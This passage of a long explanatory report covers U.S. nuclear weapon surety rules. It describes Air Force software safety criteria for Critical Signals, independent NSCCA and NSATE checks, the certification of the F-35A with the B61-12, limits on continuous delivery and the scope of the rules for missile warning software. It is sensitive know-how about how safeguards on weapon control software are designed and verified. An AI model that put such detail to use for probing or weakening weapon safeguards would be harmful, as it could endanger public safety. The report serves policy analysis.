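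Accidents can easily add more permitted risk than this. If one warhead goes through a serious fire or crash every ten years, the accident limit allows another 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁷ detonations per year, as many as the limit for normal conditions allows for the entire stockpile. Both figures are upper limits, not estimates of the actual risk, and neither includes deliberate misuse.

### Evidence for very small probabilities

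Engineers cannot confirm a one-in-a-billion limit by testing warheads and counting detonations. Instead, they study each of several barriers to detonation and argue that the barriers fail independently. If a detonation requires three barriers to fail, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the combined chance is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. Ordinary component testing can measure a failure rate of one in a thousand.

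The argument depends heavily on the three barriers failing independently. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance of a fire that defeats all three at once, the total probability is about one in a million, which is a thousand times the limit, and improving any single barrier would hardly change it.

Warhead designers therefore rely on physical differences between the barriers. The Department of Energy names three principles: isolation (the barrier around the firing parts), inoperability (the weaklinks) and incompatibility (signals that stray electricity is unlikely to reproduce). It calls for multiple passive safety subsystems, which protect the weapon without needing power or a command.

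The U.S. Air Force's 1994 edition explains that designers put weaklinks and stronglinks side by side so that both experience the same conditions at the same time. The weaklink must fail at a lower level of heat or stress than the stronglink. If the two were far apart, a fire could destroy the stronglink while the weaklink was still cool and working.

For hands-on work with nuclear explosives, the Department of Energy requires safety measures rather than setting a probability limit. Every credible sequence of events that could lead to an unintended detonation must have two independent measures to stop it, the second in case the first fails. The department prefers engineered measures to procedures. The under secretary for nuclear security must approve any work that lacks adequate independent backup.

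This approach works best for parts whose failure modes engineers can list and trace to physical causes. It is harder to apply to a neural network, because the network's errors may come from unknown gaps in its training data, and a second network trained on similar data may share those errors. A designer who used a neural network near a critical function would probably have to show that other barriers kept the weapon safe whatever the network did.

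The Air Force Safety Center reviews hand calculations, models, simulations and other analysis before anyone builds the components. It is not required to check that manufacturers followed the design exactly. The calculated probability therefore applies only to the design, and a manufacturing defect could make the real figure worse. Technicians partly address this problem by separately verifying that each critical component works as certified before they install it in an operational weapon system.

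## Air Force safety criteria for nuclear weapon software

Computers handle many of the coded commands that control nuclear weapons in modern aircraft and missiles. The U.S. Air Force sets the criteria for these computers' software in DAFMAN 91-119, a 60-page manual that it issued in March 2020 and changed in August 2022. In 2025, the service held a conference to rewrite the manual, but the 2022 text was still the public edition in July 2026.

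The manual's definition of software includes scripts, configuration files, data files and external parameters that affect how a weapon system operates, as well as logic that engineers write in code and build into a chip. Software that the National Security Agency or the Department of Energy has approved for its own equipment needs no Air Force design certification if it runs under the conditions for which the agency approved it.

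Unlike the hardware criteria, the software criteria contain no probability limits. Hardware parts fail at rates that engineers can measure, but a programming error is present from the start and takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The Air Force instead sets design rules and requires people other than the developer to check the most sensitive software.

The program manager is responsible for meeting the criteria and appoints the developer and, when necessary, a separate verification team. The Air Force Safety Center decides which requirements apply, how strictly each component must be checked and whether the verification team is independent enough. As with hardware, a program office can seek a deviation from a requirement it cannot meet.

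### Critical Signals

A *Critical Signal* is an action or a transfer of information that deliberately helps to activate a critical function, or that disables one to make the weapon safer. It starts with *human intent*, which the Air Force defines as an authorized person's action to engage the function. There are seven types:

| Signal | What it does |
|---|---|
| Authorize | Unlocks the weapon through a permissive action link or similar device |
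| Pre-arm | Gives the first, reversible consent at the start of a nuclear mission |
| Launch | Starts the rocket motors of a ground-launched weapon |
| Release | Separates a weapon from an aircraft |
| Arm | Readies the weapon so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system |
| Navigation validation | Confirms the target location before the fuze becomes active, and protects the targeting data |
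| Safing Command | Makes the weapon safe, by preventing launch or release or by disabling its ability to detonate |

The first six correspond to the six critical functions. The *Safing Command* instead makes the weapon safe, and the weapon system can send it without a new human action because the Air Force treats the human intent behind it as implicit. The system should send it when the operator withdraws consent, when a failure could affect Critical Signals, or when circumstances change so that a detonation would go against the operator's intent. Software can therefore endanger a weapon by producing a command that nobody gave or by failing to deliver the Safing Command.

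Human intent in this sense means only an operator's action at the controls. Aircraft mission planning software, for example, needs no nuclear safety design certification, because an operator later enters the targeting data into the weapon system, and that action supplies the intent. An operator who copied wrong coordinates from a faulty planning program would still have supplied human intent. Reviewers trace the path from the operator's action onward and do not trace it back to the information behind that action.

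Many components along that path cannot do any harm. Under the U.S. Air Force's test, a component affects a Critical Signal only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- its designers gave it the ability to interpret what the signal means;
- it can alter the signal in a way that would wrongly activate a critical function or prevent a return to a safe state.

The second condition does not apply if the receiver can verify that the signal is intact and valid. The receiver should also be able to verify where the signal came from. Software that can affect a Critical Signal or block a Safing Command is *nuclear critical software*.

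The program office must apply this test to the whole weapon system. Its *Critical Signal analysis* traces every signal from the human action to the critical function, lists every component in between, and records how each could affect the signal and how the design protects it. The office submits the analysis with its certification documents, in enough detail to show which signals a software update might affect.

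### A pre-arm command from switch to weapon

Suppose a bomber has a cockpit computer that reads the crew's controls, a converter that links two data networks with different formats, and a weapon computer that sends signals to the bomb. This layout is invented, but the rules below come from the manual.

Neither computer's software may contain the bomb's unique pre-arm pattern in a directly usable form before an operator acts, and the software may assemble the pattern only as a result of that action. A corresponding design criterion applies to the electronics that generate the signal.

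A crew member then gives consent to pre-arm. The cockpit display may show a function's label next to a button only if the button can start that function. Each nuclear command needs a separate control or its own series of button presses, so that pressing the same button again cannot turn "lock" into "unlock". Only one crew member can control the weapon system at a time.

The cockpit computer must confirm that all the preconditions hold before it passes the command on. If they do not, it notifies the crew and sends nothing.

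Inside the computer, the command is a pattern of ones and zeros. Designers must choose patterns that differ in as many places as possible, and flipping two bits must never turn one valid pattern into another. If "pre-arm" were 10110100 and "monitor" were 10110111, two errors could turn a harmless command into a dangerous one, because the patterns differ only in the last two places. Changing "monitor" to 01101001 would make them differ in six places. Designers must also avoid exact opposites, presumably because a fault that inverted every bit would turn one command into the other.

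The cockpit computer encrypts the pre-arm command and sends it to the converter, which changes its digital format. The converter has no key, so it cannot interpret the command, and the weapon computer will reject the message if the converter damages it. The converter therefore has no safety impact on the command.

Encryption alone would not be enough, because with some methods an attacker who cannot read a message can still flip bits in it and change the decrypted text predictably. An attacker might also record a valid message and resend it later. The converter is harmless only if the weapon computer can detect altered and forged messages. The Air Force separately requires message formats that a malicious actor cannot spoof.

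The converter could also stop working. If it loses a pre-arm command, the bomb stays safe. But if it also carries Safing Commands and loses one, the bomb could stay pre-armed after the crew has tried to make it safe. Encryption does not prevent this, because the weapon computer cannot check a message that never arrives. Whether the converter counts as nuclear critical therefore depends on which other commands it carries, and probably on whether the weapon computer automatically makes the bomb safe when messages stop arriving.

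The weapon computer validates every bit of the message, then overwrites it with an unrelated value. The cockpit computer erases its own copy after sending. The weapon computer then sends the unique signal to the bomb and erases that too. If the signal is damaged, the software may repair it only with standard error-correcting codes, whose result is mathematically fixed. A program that guessed the missing part would be supplying information that is supposed to come from a person.

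### Human intent rules

U.S. Air Force criteria make it harder to launch or release a nuclear weapon than to withdraw. Software may issue the final, irreversible launch or release signal only after two distinct human affirmations, neither of which the operator could give by accident. Until the moment of launch or release, the operator can withdraw with a single action, and the software must then cancel the Critical Signals already issued and return to its earlier state.

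An operator can satisfy the requirement for affirmations either by pre-arming the weapon and then commanding its launch or release, or by pre-arming and authorizing it. In the second case, software may automate the launch or release. A bomber's computer could, for example, drop the bomb at the calculated point without another command from the crew. Authorization does not count if the crew entered the code before the nuclear mission began, and a person must then command the release.

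The rule allows one operator to give both affirmations, although the two-person rule and the missile design criteria impose separate limits.

The Air Force also discourages designs that proceed unless someone objects. Its example is a system that pre-arms a weapon automatically unless the operator activates a switch, and so would go ahead if the operator were distracted, injured or absent. The manual uses "should" for this principle, but the mandatory "shall" for the rules on affirmation and withdrawal. However, the mandatory rule against assembling the pre-arm signal without an operator's action would already rule out the example in a weapon that uses a unique signal.

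Software must also identify incorrect entries and notify the operator in time to correct them. For instance, it can reject a code in the wrong format, but the human intent rules do not require it to evaluate whether a properly entered command is wise.

### Safety and reliability

Some software failures stop a weapon from working without making it less safe. If a crew consents to pre-arm a bomb and the software fails to deliver the command, the mission may fail, but nobody has lost control of the weapon. The U.S. Air Force classes this as a reliability problem. If the crew withdraws consent and the software fails to deliver that message, the bomb stays pre-armed against the crew's wishes, which is a safety problem.

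Software that cancels Critical Signals or issues Safing Commands must meet its deadlines even under worst-case conditions, but slow delivery of a pre-arm command is not a safety concern. Safing Commands take priority over every other type of message.

Designers can use this distinction to avoid proving that a complicated computer is reliable. The manual suggests placing a small device between the main processor and the critical function. The processor regularly sends the device a "keep alive" message. If the messages stop for long enough, the device deactivates all critical functions. The weapon is therefore left safe if the operating system crashes, and reviewers can concentrate on a device with only one function. The Air Force considers this a viable approach for pre-arm consent and authorization, though the main software still has to meet the requirements for monitoring.

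According to the manual, none of its requirements will reduce a weapon system's reliability. That is hard to accept as a general claim, because any device that shuts a system down can do so at the wrong time. Suppose the processor sends ten keep-alive messages a second, or 36,000 an hour, and each has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of getting lost.

- If the device acts after three missed messages in a row, false shutdowns occur about 36,000 × 0.01³ = 0.036 times an hour, or once every 28 hours.
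- If it waits for five missed messages, they occur about 36,000 × 0.01⁵ = 0.0000036 times an hour, or once every 32 years.

The second setting is far more reliable but takes about half a second to react to a real failure, instead of 0.3 seconds. On a real mission, each false shutdown would cancel a consent that the crew meant to give. The manual does not specify how long the device should wait, so designers have to balance the risk of false shutdowns against the risk of reacting too slowly to a real failure.

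### The fault rule

When software detects a fault that could affect Critical Signals and cannot recover from it, it must stop all Critical Signals and return to a known safe state. It must do the same if it detects an unauthorized change to its own code while running. The U.S. Air Force treats an unrecoverable failure as an implied withdrawal of human intent, so the operator does not have to act.

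To apply the rule, developers must first list the faults that could affect Critical Signals and set maximum acceptable rates for the temporary or recoverable ones. The verification team checks that the list is complete. The software should detect faults whatever their cause, including broken hardware, programming errors and attacks. Each nuclear critical processor also needs a *watchdog timer*, a hardware clock that helps detect when the software has failed. When the watchdog gives a warning, the software must shut down in a controlled way.

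The software must respond to a fault within the longest delay that operations can tolerate or the time left before an irreversible event, whichever is shorter. For example, if a crew could tolerate a two-second delay but the bomb is due to drop in half a second, the software has half a second to respond. It must also report the fault and its response to the operator within that time.

Taken literally, the rule to stop "all" Critical Signals would also stop a Safing Command, the Critical Signal that makes the weapon safe. A separate requirement resolves this contradiction by requiring software to always try to send a Safing Command after a failure that calls for one, even if the weapon is about to lose power.

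For navigation, the safe response is to mark the position data as invalid and prevent arming.

The fault rule works well for weapon control because a weapon that does nothing is safe, but the rule applies only to detected faults. If software calculates a wrong result that passes all its checks, the rule does not make it stop.

### Three levels of checking

Since fault detection cannot catch every error, the Air Force also requires checks before the software enters service. *Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis* (NSCCA) is the strictest, and includes a search for sabotage. *Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation* (NSATE) is also independent but assumes that any defects are honest mistakes. *Nuclear Safety Regression Testing* is a selective retest after an update that leaves the nuclear critical source code unchanged. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes them as follows:

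| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that the software meets the safety requirements, does nothing else that could violate nuclear safety and contains nothing malicious | Show that the software meets the safety requirements | Show that an update has not disturbed Critical Signals or Safing Commands |
| Who does it | An independent organization | An independent organization | The developer, or an organization the program office chooses |
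| Source of the tests | The team writes its own tests for sabotage and unintended actions | The team may use the developer's tests | The developer's existing qualification tests |
| Secrecy toward the developer | The team may not share its methods, plans or other verification data | The same | None beyond standard procedures |
| Protection of the check itself | Special measures against sabotage, and records that nobody can forge or disown | Industry-standard security | Industry-standard security |
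| Main trigger | The software starts, affects or validates a Critical Signal | The software handles targeting or navigation data, tests critical components, or carries a signal without affecting it | An update to other software that interacts with nuclear critical software |

For NSCCA and NSATE, the verification team turns the program's certification requirements into broad objectives, then into detailed requirements, then into tests. It must show that nothing was lost at any step. The Safety Center must approve the plan before the team carries it out, and the team sends its final report directly to the center.

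The team must work from the source code, not only from documents or models. Analysis and inspection can usually show that software complies with the criteria, but running it is more likely to reveal strange behaviour in a complex system. The final check takes place on hardware equivalent to the production version, or on a simulation the team can show is equivalent.

### Independence and secrecy

An NSCCA or NSATE team must be independent of the developer in management, finances and technical work. The two cannot belong to the same company. If both are government organizations, they may not share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. A verifier who leaves the team cannot join the developer's side of the same program for three years or one software release cycle, whichever is longer.

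Everyone on the team signs a nondisclosure agreement. A developer who knew the tests could produce software that passed them and misbehaved elsewhere, either on purpose or by concentrating on what the tests cover. When the team reports an error, it must therefore not reveal which procedure found it. This probably makes some errors harder for the developer to reproduce and fix.

The developer can share information with the evaluation teams. An NSATE team may use the developer's test procedures but cannot give improved versions back to the developer. An NSCCA team may see the developer's tests for sabotage only after writing its own, so that it does not miss the same things the developer missed. If an error looks like deliberate sabotage, the team must report it directly to the Safety Center.

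Both types of check should end with a *bit-for-bit comparison*. The team rebuilds the program from the source code it has examined and compares the result with the program the developer delivered. Without this step, a developer could show the team clean source code and deliver a program built from different code.

For the comparison to work, both organizations need the same compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program. If that compiler secretly inserts malicious code, both copies will contain it and the comparison will show no difference. The Air Force tries to prevent this through the way the tools are bought. The verification team gets its tools from the original supplier instead of copying the developer's. The developer can also use "blind buys", in which the seller does not know the tools are for a nuclear weapon system.

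### What triggers each check

For example, if a developer wrote the software for the bomber's converter specially for the weapon system, it needs NSATE when new, even though it cannot affect the pre-arm command. A later update may need only regression testing, as long as encryption still protects the command and the converter still cannot interpret it. A commercial converter does not meet this trigger for NSATE, but the developer should buy it in a way that protects the supply chain.

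Any component that shares memory with nuclear critical software requires NSCCA, however minor its function, because an error even in a program that only adjusts a display could overwrite part of a launch command. Designers can avoid this requirement by running the component on a separate processor or by using an operating system that strictly separates its memory from that of the critical software.

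Navigation software normally needs NSATE. The U.S. Air Force allows an exception if the weapon system combines at least two independent sources that use different physical phenomena, such as an inertial system and a radar. But the software that combines the sources will most likely need NSCCA, because it affects navigation validation. The same reasoning applies to dual phenomenology in missile warning.

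The check required for security software depends on whether a person takes part. Software that contributes to a weapon system's security "with human interaction" gets NSATE, while software that is solely responsible for security and works without human involvement gets NSCCA. For example, software that shows a guard a possible intruder would get NSATE, and software that alone decides whether to open a storage vault would get NSCCA. The same division applies to software that protects weapons from abnormal environments. Security systems that the National Security Agency has certified need neither check, and the Safety Center can also accept approval from other agencies.

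Neither of these definitions covers two automatic components that share responsibility for security, because neither component is solely responsible and neither involves a person. The definitions also do not depend on how much the person contributes, so software whose alerts a guard always accepts without looking would still qualify for the less strict check.

Certified software needs a new check if it is moved to a different processor or rebuilt with different tools, even if its source code stays the same. The new check is the same type as before but focuses on the effects of the change. When modified software needs another NSCCA, the team must analyse the modification and every component that interfaces with the software. Program offices cannot use continuous delivery, in which developers release frequent updates with little delay, for software that needs NSCCA or NSATE.

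Regression tests focus on the interfaces between the updated software and the software that would need an independent check, because whole-system tests can miss errors there. The Safety Center can also require regression tests when small changes to uncertified components have built up over several releases.

### The 2025 rewrite and AI-generated code

The Air Force Safety Center held a three-day conference at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico in June 2025 to rewrite the manual. More than 80 weapons safety experts, including people from industry, took part, according to Segura in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*. The organisers wanted to give development programs more flexibility and to keep up with emerging technology and cyber requirements. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who headed the center's weapons safety division, promised to help programs comply "without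 slowing you down".

A photo caption in the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) gives the new edition's expected publication date as later in 2025. No new edition has been found, and a copy from July 13, 2026 still contained the 2022 text. That text does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning. Segura's account of the conference does not mention them either, although "emerging technology" could include them.

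Very little of the draft is public. Catanach's (2025) captioned photograph of the conference, *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write*, identifies one passage under discussion as section 4.3.1.2. The 2022 text has no section with that number, so the drafters had probably reorganised the verification chapter.

A new edition would also have to reflect the 2024 surety standards. The 2022 manual is about software, but it quotes the old fourth standard, which does not mention digital access.

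In the meantime, the Department of Defense has issued general rules for programmers who use AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the guidance on August 31, 2026, and it took effect on September 8. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record the models and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These reports do not make clear whether the guidance covers nuclear weapon software.

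The 2022 manual already covers AI-generated code to some extent, because its requirements apply to all source code, including code generated by other software. The verification team should be able to understand and audit that code easily. A language model could therefore write part of a weapon computer's program in C, and the team could examine it like any other C program. A neural network running inside the weapon computer would be much harder to examine, because verifiers could not read its parameters as instructions.

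## How a software change to a nuclear-capable aircraft is certified

Independent software checks are one stage of nuclear certification, a process the U.S. Air Force sets out in instruction DAFI 63-125. The instruction dates from January 2020, and the Air Force last changed it on March 17, 2026.

The process has two parts, design certification and operational certification. *Design certification* establishes that an item is safe and works with the weapon, and the program manager is responsible for obtaining it. *Operational certification* establishes that a unit can use the item properly. The *lead or using command*, the large Air Force organization whose units fly the aircraft, is responsible for it. A new weapon system is nuclear-certified once its design and its first unit have both passed.

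### The F-35A and the B61-12

The F-35A fighter received certification to carry the B61-12 gravity bomb on October 12, 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35A officially certified to carry nuclear bomb* (2024). A spokesman for the F-35 Joint Program Office said no new fighter or bomber had received nuclear certification since the early 1990s. The process took more than ten years, involved 16 government and industry organizations, and finished about three months before the date the United States had promised its NATO allies.

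The last flight test for design certification took place on September 21, 2021 (Overt Defense, *F-35A Completes Nuclear Design Certification Process Flight Test Program*, 2021). Two F-35As dropped two B61-12 test assemblies over the Tonopah Test Range in Nevada. According to Heflin's *F-35A complete 5th generation fighter test milestone*, these were the most realistic test versions of the bomb that an F-35A had yet released. The Departments of Defense and Energy then analysed the data to confirm that the aircraft and bomb had performed correctly.

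Certification came just over two years after that flight. The published dates do not show how much of that time went to analysis, paperwork or training. The bomb's schedule also mattered, because the first production B61-12 did not appear until November 2021. The Joint Program Office gave no figure for the cost of certifying the aircraft. Breaking Defense cites an estimate of $9.6 billion in 2022 dollars, but that is for the bomb program.

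The certification covers only a specific combination of aircraft, weapon and unit. The F-35A may carry the B61-12 but not older B61 bombs, and the F-35B and F-35C may carry neither. Only F-35As at designated U.S. Air Force units qualify. Heflin explains that other units do not receive the equipment and staff needed to configure and maintain nuclear-capable aircraft.

When the F-35A's nuclear certification became public in March 2024, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in The War Zone's *F-35A is officially certified for nuclear strike*, described it as design certification, with operational certification of units in Europe still to come. The Joint Program Office, however, said that aircraft at designated units already had both certifications. Both accounts can be true, because certifying the system requires only one unit to pass, and each later unit must still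 train its crews and undergo its own inspection.

Allied air forces must meet the same criteria. The U.S. Air Force may not let another country use American nuclear weapons until it has confirmation that the country's aircraft, equipment and procedures comply. *Farnborough 2026* (Jennings, 2026) reports that Britain will start to receive its 12 nuclear-capable F-35As in the early 2030s. Britain will presumably have to confirm that they comply.

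### From proposal to plan

Certifying the whole aircraft does not automatically certify later changes to it. Suppose the F-35A program office wants to modify the software that carries the pilot's pre-arm consent to the bomb. This change is hypothetical because the aircraft's design is not public in that much detail, but the steps below are those in the Air Force's instruction and software manual.

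The program office first submits a *Nuclear Certification Impact Statement*, at least 45 days before it asks companies for proposals or reaches an equivalent milestone. The statement describes the change and gives the program manager's view of what it could affect:

- the interface between the aircraft and the bomb;
- compliance with the safety design criteria;
- the weapon system safety rules;
- the *technical orders*, which are the official instructions for operating and maintaining the aircraft;
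- the training and inspection of units.

The office attaches its Critical Signal analysis, which the U.S. Air Force requires even for a component that only exchanges data with something on the signal's path.

The statement goes to a certification management team at the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, which manages the certification program. The team circulates it to the *process owners*, the organizations responsible for each part of certification, including the Safety Center and the command that flies the aircraft. If they find no certification action is necessary, the team sends the program manager a "no impact" letter and the process ends.

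Otherwise, the team drafts a basic *Certification Requirements Plan*, which lists the tasks and documents the change will need. The program manager adds how and when the office will complete them. All relevant process owners sign the full plan, and the team approves it. If the program changes later, the manager must revise the plan and collect signatures again.

This arrangement depends on the program manager recognizing, with the command's help, that a change might affect certification. A manager who wrongly thinks a change has no effect might never submit a statement, and the process owners would then have nothing to review.

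The guidance for making that judgment is also out of date. The certification instruction refers managers to AFI 91-103 to find out what needs certification. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (U.S. Air Force, 2020) replaced AFI 91-103 ten weeks after the instruction came out, but the instruction's March 2026 revision still cites the old document.

### Verification and design certification

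Once the plan is approved, the developer writes the new software and an independent team checks it. The hypothetical change affects a Critical Signal, so it needs NSCCA, the strictest check. The team writes a *discrepancy report* for every error it finds in the version intended for release. The Safety Center, or an official it authorizes, decides which errors affect safety, and the developer must correct or mitigate those.

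The program office should submit only complete releases. It should not submit a version with a known nuclear safety problem and promise to fix it in the next one, as commercial developers commonly do with less serious bugs.

The office then compiles a *Nuclear Surety Evaluation*, its written case that the change complies with the criteria. The document summarizes the verification results and identifies any criterion the design does not meet. For each shortfall, the program manager must assess how likely it is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be, decide what to do about it, and obtain formal acceptance of the risk from the responsible authority.

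The Safety Center uses this evidence to decide whether to grant nuclear safety design certification. It can certify an item with restrictions, which appear in the certification list and the technical orders.

Several other organizations have to give their approval as well. The plan for a particular change specifies which of the following parts apply:

| Part of certification | What it establishes | Who decides |
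|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | The aircraft and bomb work together physically, electrically and in the expected environments | Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center |
| Nuclear safety design | The design meets the safety criteria | Air Force Safety Center |
| Weapon system safety rules | The rules are adequate for the modified system | The surety group studies the system, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment approves new or revised rules |
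| Technical orders | The written procedures are complete, accurate and safe | The agency that manages the technical orders |
| Operational certification | A unit's people can carry out the mission safely | The lead or using command |

The hypothetical change could require compatibility tests, because the software is part of the equipment the aircraft uses to monitor and control the bomb. The Nuclear Weapons Center and Sandia National Laboratories, a Department of Energy laboratory, decide whether they are necessary. Sandia also maintains the drawing that records how compatible a given aircraft and bomb are, and under what restrictions. When the work is complete, the Nuclear Weapons Center updates a statement that defines the aircraft's certified configuration.

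The Nuclear Weapons Center's commander signs the *Design Certification Summary* after all the required design approvals have arrived. Any approving organization can therefore hold up a change by withholding its approval, but none can certify it alone. The U.S. Air Force's instruction sets no deadline for these decisions.

### Operational certification and release

The *Master Nuclear Certification List* is the Air Force's sole authority on whether equipment, software or a facility is certified. After design certification, the list shows the new software's status as "Design", which means units may not yet use it in nuclear operations.

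For a new aircraft, the command then trains the unit's crews and maintainers, certifies them under the program that screens people for nuclear duties, and gives them surety training. The unit must pass an *initial nuclear surety inspection* with a rating of "Ready".

A software change may need much less. The command coordinates with the Safety Center to decide whether a new inspection is necessary. If the change altered the steps pilots follow to give consent, for example, they would need new training. If it only corrected an internal timing error, operational certification might involve very little.

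When the command confirms that its part is complete, the Nuclear Weapons Center's commander signs a *Nuclear Certification Summary* and the status on the list changes to "Nuclear". The center updates the list on the last working day of each month, or sooner if operations require it, and units with a nuclear mission must review the changes at least monthly. NATO host nations cannot access the list, so the center gives them an extract as a spreadsheet.

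After certification, the program manager recommends releasing the software, and the command authorizes the release, with restrictions if necessary. The program office then issues a *time compliance technical order*, which requires units to make the modification within a set period.

The command can also authorize an earlier release only for conventional missions or training. This lets a dual-capable fighter receive an urgent improvement to, say, its radar without waiting for nuclear certification. But an aircraft with uncertified software is barred from nuclear operations, so a squadron with both missions might have to keep some aircraft on the older version.

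Officials monitor the software for as long as it is in service, looking for problems in inspection results, test results and reports of safety deficiencies. If they decide to modify the software again, the program office starts over with a new impact statement.

### Rules for continuous delivery

Many software companies use continuous delivery to release small updates weekly or even daily, because automated tests replace most manual review. An attachment the U.S. Air Force added to its software manual in August 2022 explains where nuclear programs may use this approach.

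The Air Force says continuous delivery is banned for nuclear critical software because the practice assumes that the developer's tests, the automated release tests and any extra tests the program office orders are sufficient. For such software, the service considers that assumption contrary to Department of Defense policy.

Other software on the same aircraft can receive frequent updates if the design meets these conditions:

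- **Separation.** The nuclear critical software shares no memory with the frequently updated software.
- **One-way data.** The nuclear critical software accepts no data or commands from the frequently updated software. It may send status information out, but only automatically and over a physically one-way connection.
- **Encryption.** Any Critical Signal that passes outside the nuclear critical software's control must be encrypted, and outside software must have no means of decrypting it.
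- **Regression tests.** Automated tests run on every release, and also cover any hardware that the two kinds of software share, such as a network controller.

The one-way rule prohibits even a simple request for information. For example, a cockpit program that displays whether the bomb is locked in place may receive that status once a second but may not request it, because a request is an input, and a badly formed one could trigger an error in the receiving software. A data bus on which a controller controls which devices may transmit does not count as one-way either, because changes to the outside software could alter how the connection behaves.

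These conditions exclude many programs that seem harmless. A developer could frequently update an application that draws weather on a map, but not touchscreen software that passes the pilot's pre-arm consent to the weapon computer, because the touchscreen software sends a command to nuclear critical software.

The attachment is inconsistent about whether continuous delivery is allowed for software that needs NSATE, the independent check that does not look for sabotage. Its general statement allows continuous delivery for software that is not nuclear critical, but a more specific paragraph prohibits it for any software that needs NSATE, including some navigation software that is not nuclear critical. A cautious program office would follow the stricter paragraph.

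The first release must go through full certification. The independent verification team also reviews the system design, the release process and the regression tests, but it does not have to examine every later update. If the team and the Safety Center agree that the design meets the conditions, the center should allow regular updates without certifying each one.

The Safety Center can order a new independent check of unchanged nuclear critical software if enough changes have built up around it. When regression tests take too long, program offices should add resources to run them faster rather than cut tests to meet a release date. Under the manual's broad definition of software, new parameters for a learned component would probably count as a software change.

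### Independent checks and the pace of modernization

The U.S. Air Force gives three technical reasons for not certifying nuclear critical software one component at a time. Critical components can affect one another in ways that separate tests do not reveal. They can also interact with non-critical components, and a component that is safe alone may become unsafe when it shares a processor or memory with others. The Air Force adds that civil regulators, including the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for power plants, also require independent verification.

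The first two reasons explain why someone must test the whole system, but the developer could do that testing. The reason for using an independent tester is that a developer's automated tests could easily miss the same faults the developer missed, or be written to avoid malicious code the developer had planted.

The main argument against the process is that it takes too long. The public evidence that program offices agree is indirect. Segura quotes Colonel Andrew Lazar of the Safety Center as saying that the best feedback comes from program offices "because they have to implement the guidance". The promise of more flexibility in the 2025 rewrite also suggests that some offices found the 2022 rules too rigid.

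Delay can also reduce safety. Suppose an independent check takes six months and the team can handle only one release at a time. If engineers find a security flaw just after a check begins, the fix could wait six months for the team and another six for its own check. Offices might also combine many changes into each release to reduce the number of checks, which would make each release harder to examine.

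The F-35's record provides little support for blaming nuclear certification for the program's software problems. Mesch (2025) reported in *DOT&E* that the Pentagon's operational test office found "no improvement" in how well the program met its schedule and performance guidelines for software. A year later the office wrote that software upgrades had "stagnated", according to Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026). The office attributed the trouble with the newest upgrade, TR-3, to unstable software, missing capabilities and newly discovered deficiencies. These are general development problems, and the aircraft's nuclear certification had finished ahead of schedule.

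TR-3 could still create substantial certification work. According to the test office, DOT&E, it replaces the aircraft's core processors, memory system and cockpit displays. If the F-35A's nuclear functions use the replaced processors, moving their software to the new ones will require another NSCCA before TR-3 aircraft can take on the nuclear mission.

By the end of September 2025, manufacturers had delivered 158 F-35s with TR-3, but DOT&E considered none of those delivered to the US services combat-capable. The program had disabled some existing combat functions to make the software stable. The Air Force told Breaking Defense that it expects all its F-35As to have a nuclear-certified configuration eventually, whichever production lot they come from. It also said that the aircraft does not need Block 4, the wider set of upgrades that TR-3 supports, to carry the B61-12.

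The Air Force tries to reduce certification delays by making fewer changes to the software that needs certification. Program offices are supposed to design each system so that the components affecting Critical Signals rarely need updates. For example, a small, separate program that handles only pre-arm consent might go years without a change while the radar and display software is updated every month. This separation is easiest to build into a new aircraft. In an older aircraft whose nuclear and conventional functions share a processor, engineers would first have to separate them, and that redesign would need full certification.

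## Whether the surety rules reach missile warning

Under the public rules, the Air Force Safety Center would probably not have to certify a contractor's new software for the missile warning ground station at Buckley, even if the software decides whether a bright spot in the infrared data is a rocket. The main reason is that people make decisions between a launch report and the use of a weapon. However, a few broad phrases in the rules could be read as requiring certification, and the directives that deal most directly with nuclear command and control are classified.

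### The definition of a nuclear weapon system

The Department of Defense's definition of a nuclear weapon system does not mention sensors or warning networks. The ground station could fall within it only as "associated" support equipment or an associated facility. That reading is strained because the station does not support any particular weapon. It would report the same launches if the United States had no Minuteman missiles, and it also warns troops abroad of short-range attacks.

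Other passages support the narrower reading. In its 2024 instruction, the Department of Defense directs its head of operational testing to report on how well nuclear weapons, nuclear weapon systems, and nuclear command and control systems would survive in combat. A separate entry for command and control would be unnecessary if those systems already counted as nuclear weapon systems. A U.S. Air Force policy directive (2017) lists missile warning among the "support forces", alongside tankers and reconnaissance aircraft, and lists missiles, bombers and fighters separately as weapons systems.

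The purpose of certification also suggests a narrow scope. Reviewers judge equipment by what it might do to a weapon. The ground station sends nothing to a weapon, so even a completely false launch report would not make it fail their tests.

The Department of Defense's safety manual requires the military departments to certify support equipment and software that affect nuclear surety, but this requirement is part of a duty to certify nuclear weapon systems. A false warning could arguably affect surety far more than a faulty hoist, but if the President orders a launch because of the warning, the launch is still authorized, so it is not a surety failure as the department defines one.

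### The software manual's five categories

The U.S. Air Force sets out the scope of its software manual in more detail. The manual applies to nuclear weapon system software that fits any of five descriptions:

| Paragraph | What it covers | Does it cover the detection software at Buckley? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2.1 | Software that handles data to target, pre-arm, arm, launch, release, authorize, monitor or make safe a nuclear weapon | Only if "monitor" or "target" has an unusually wide meaning |
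| 2.2.2 | Software written specially to control essential systems, such as hoists, in buildings where crews keep weapons | No |
| 2.2.3 | Programmable and custom chips that handle the data described in 2.2.1 | Only if "monitor" or "target" has an unusually wide meaning |
| 2.2.4 | Software that tests the connection to a warhead or bomb, or tests critical components | No |
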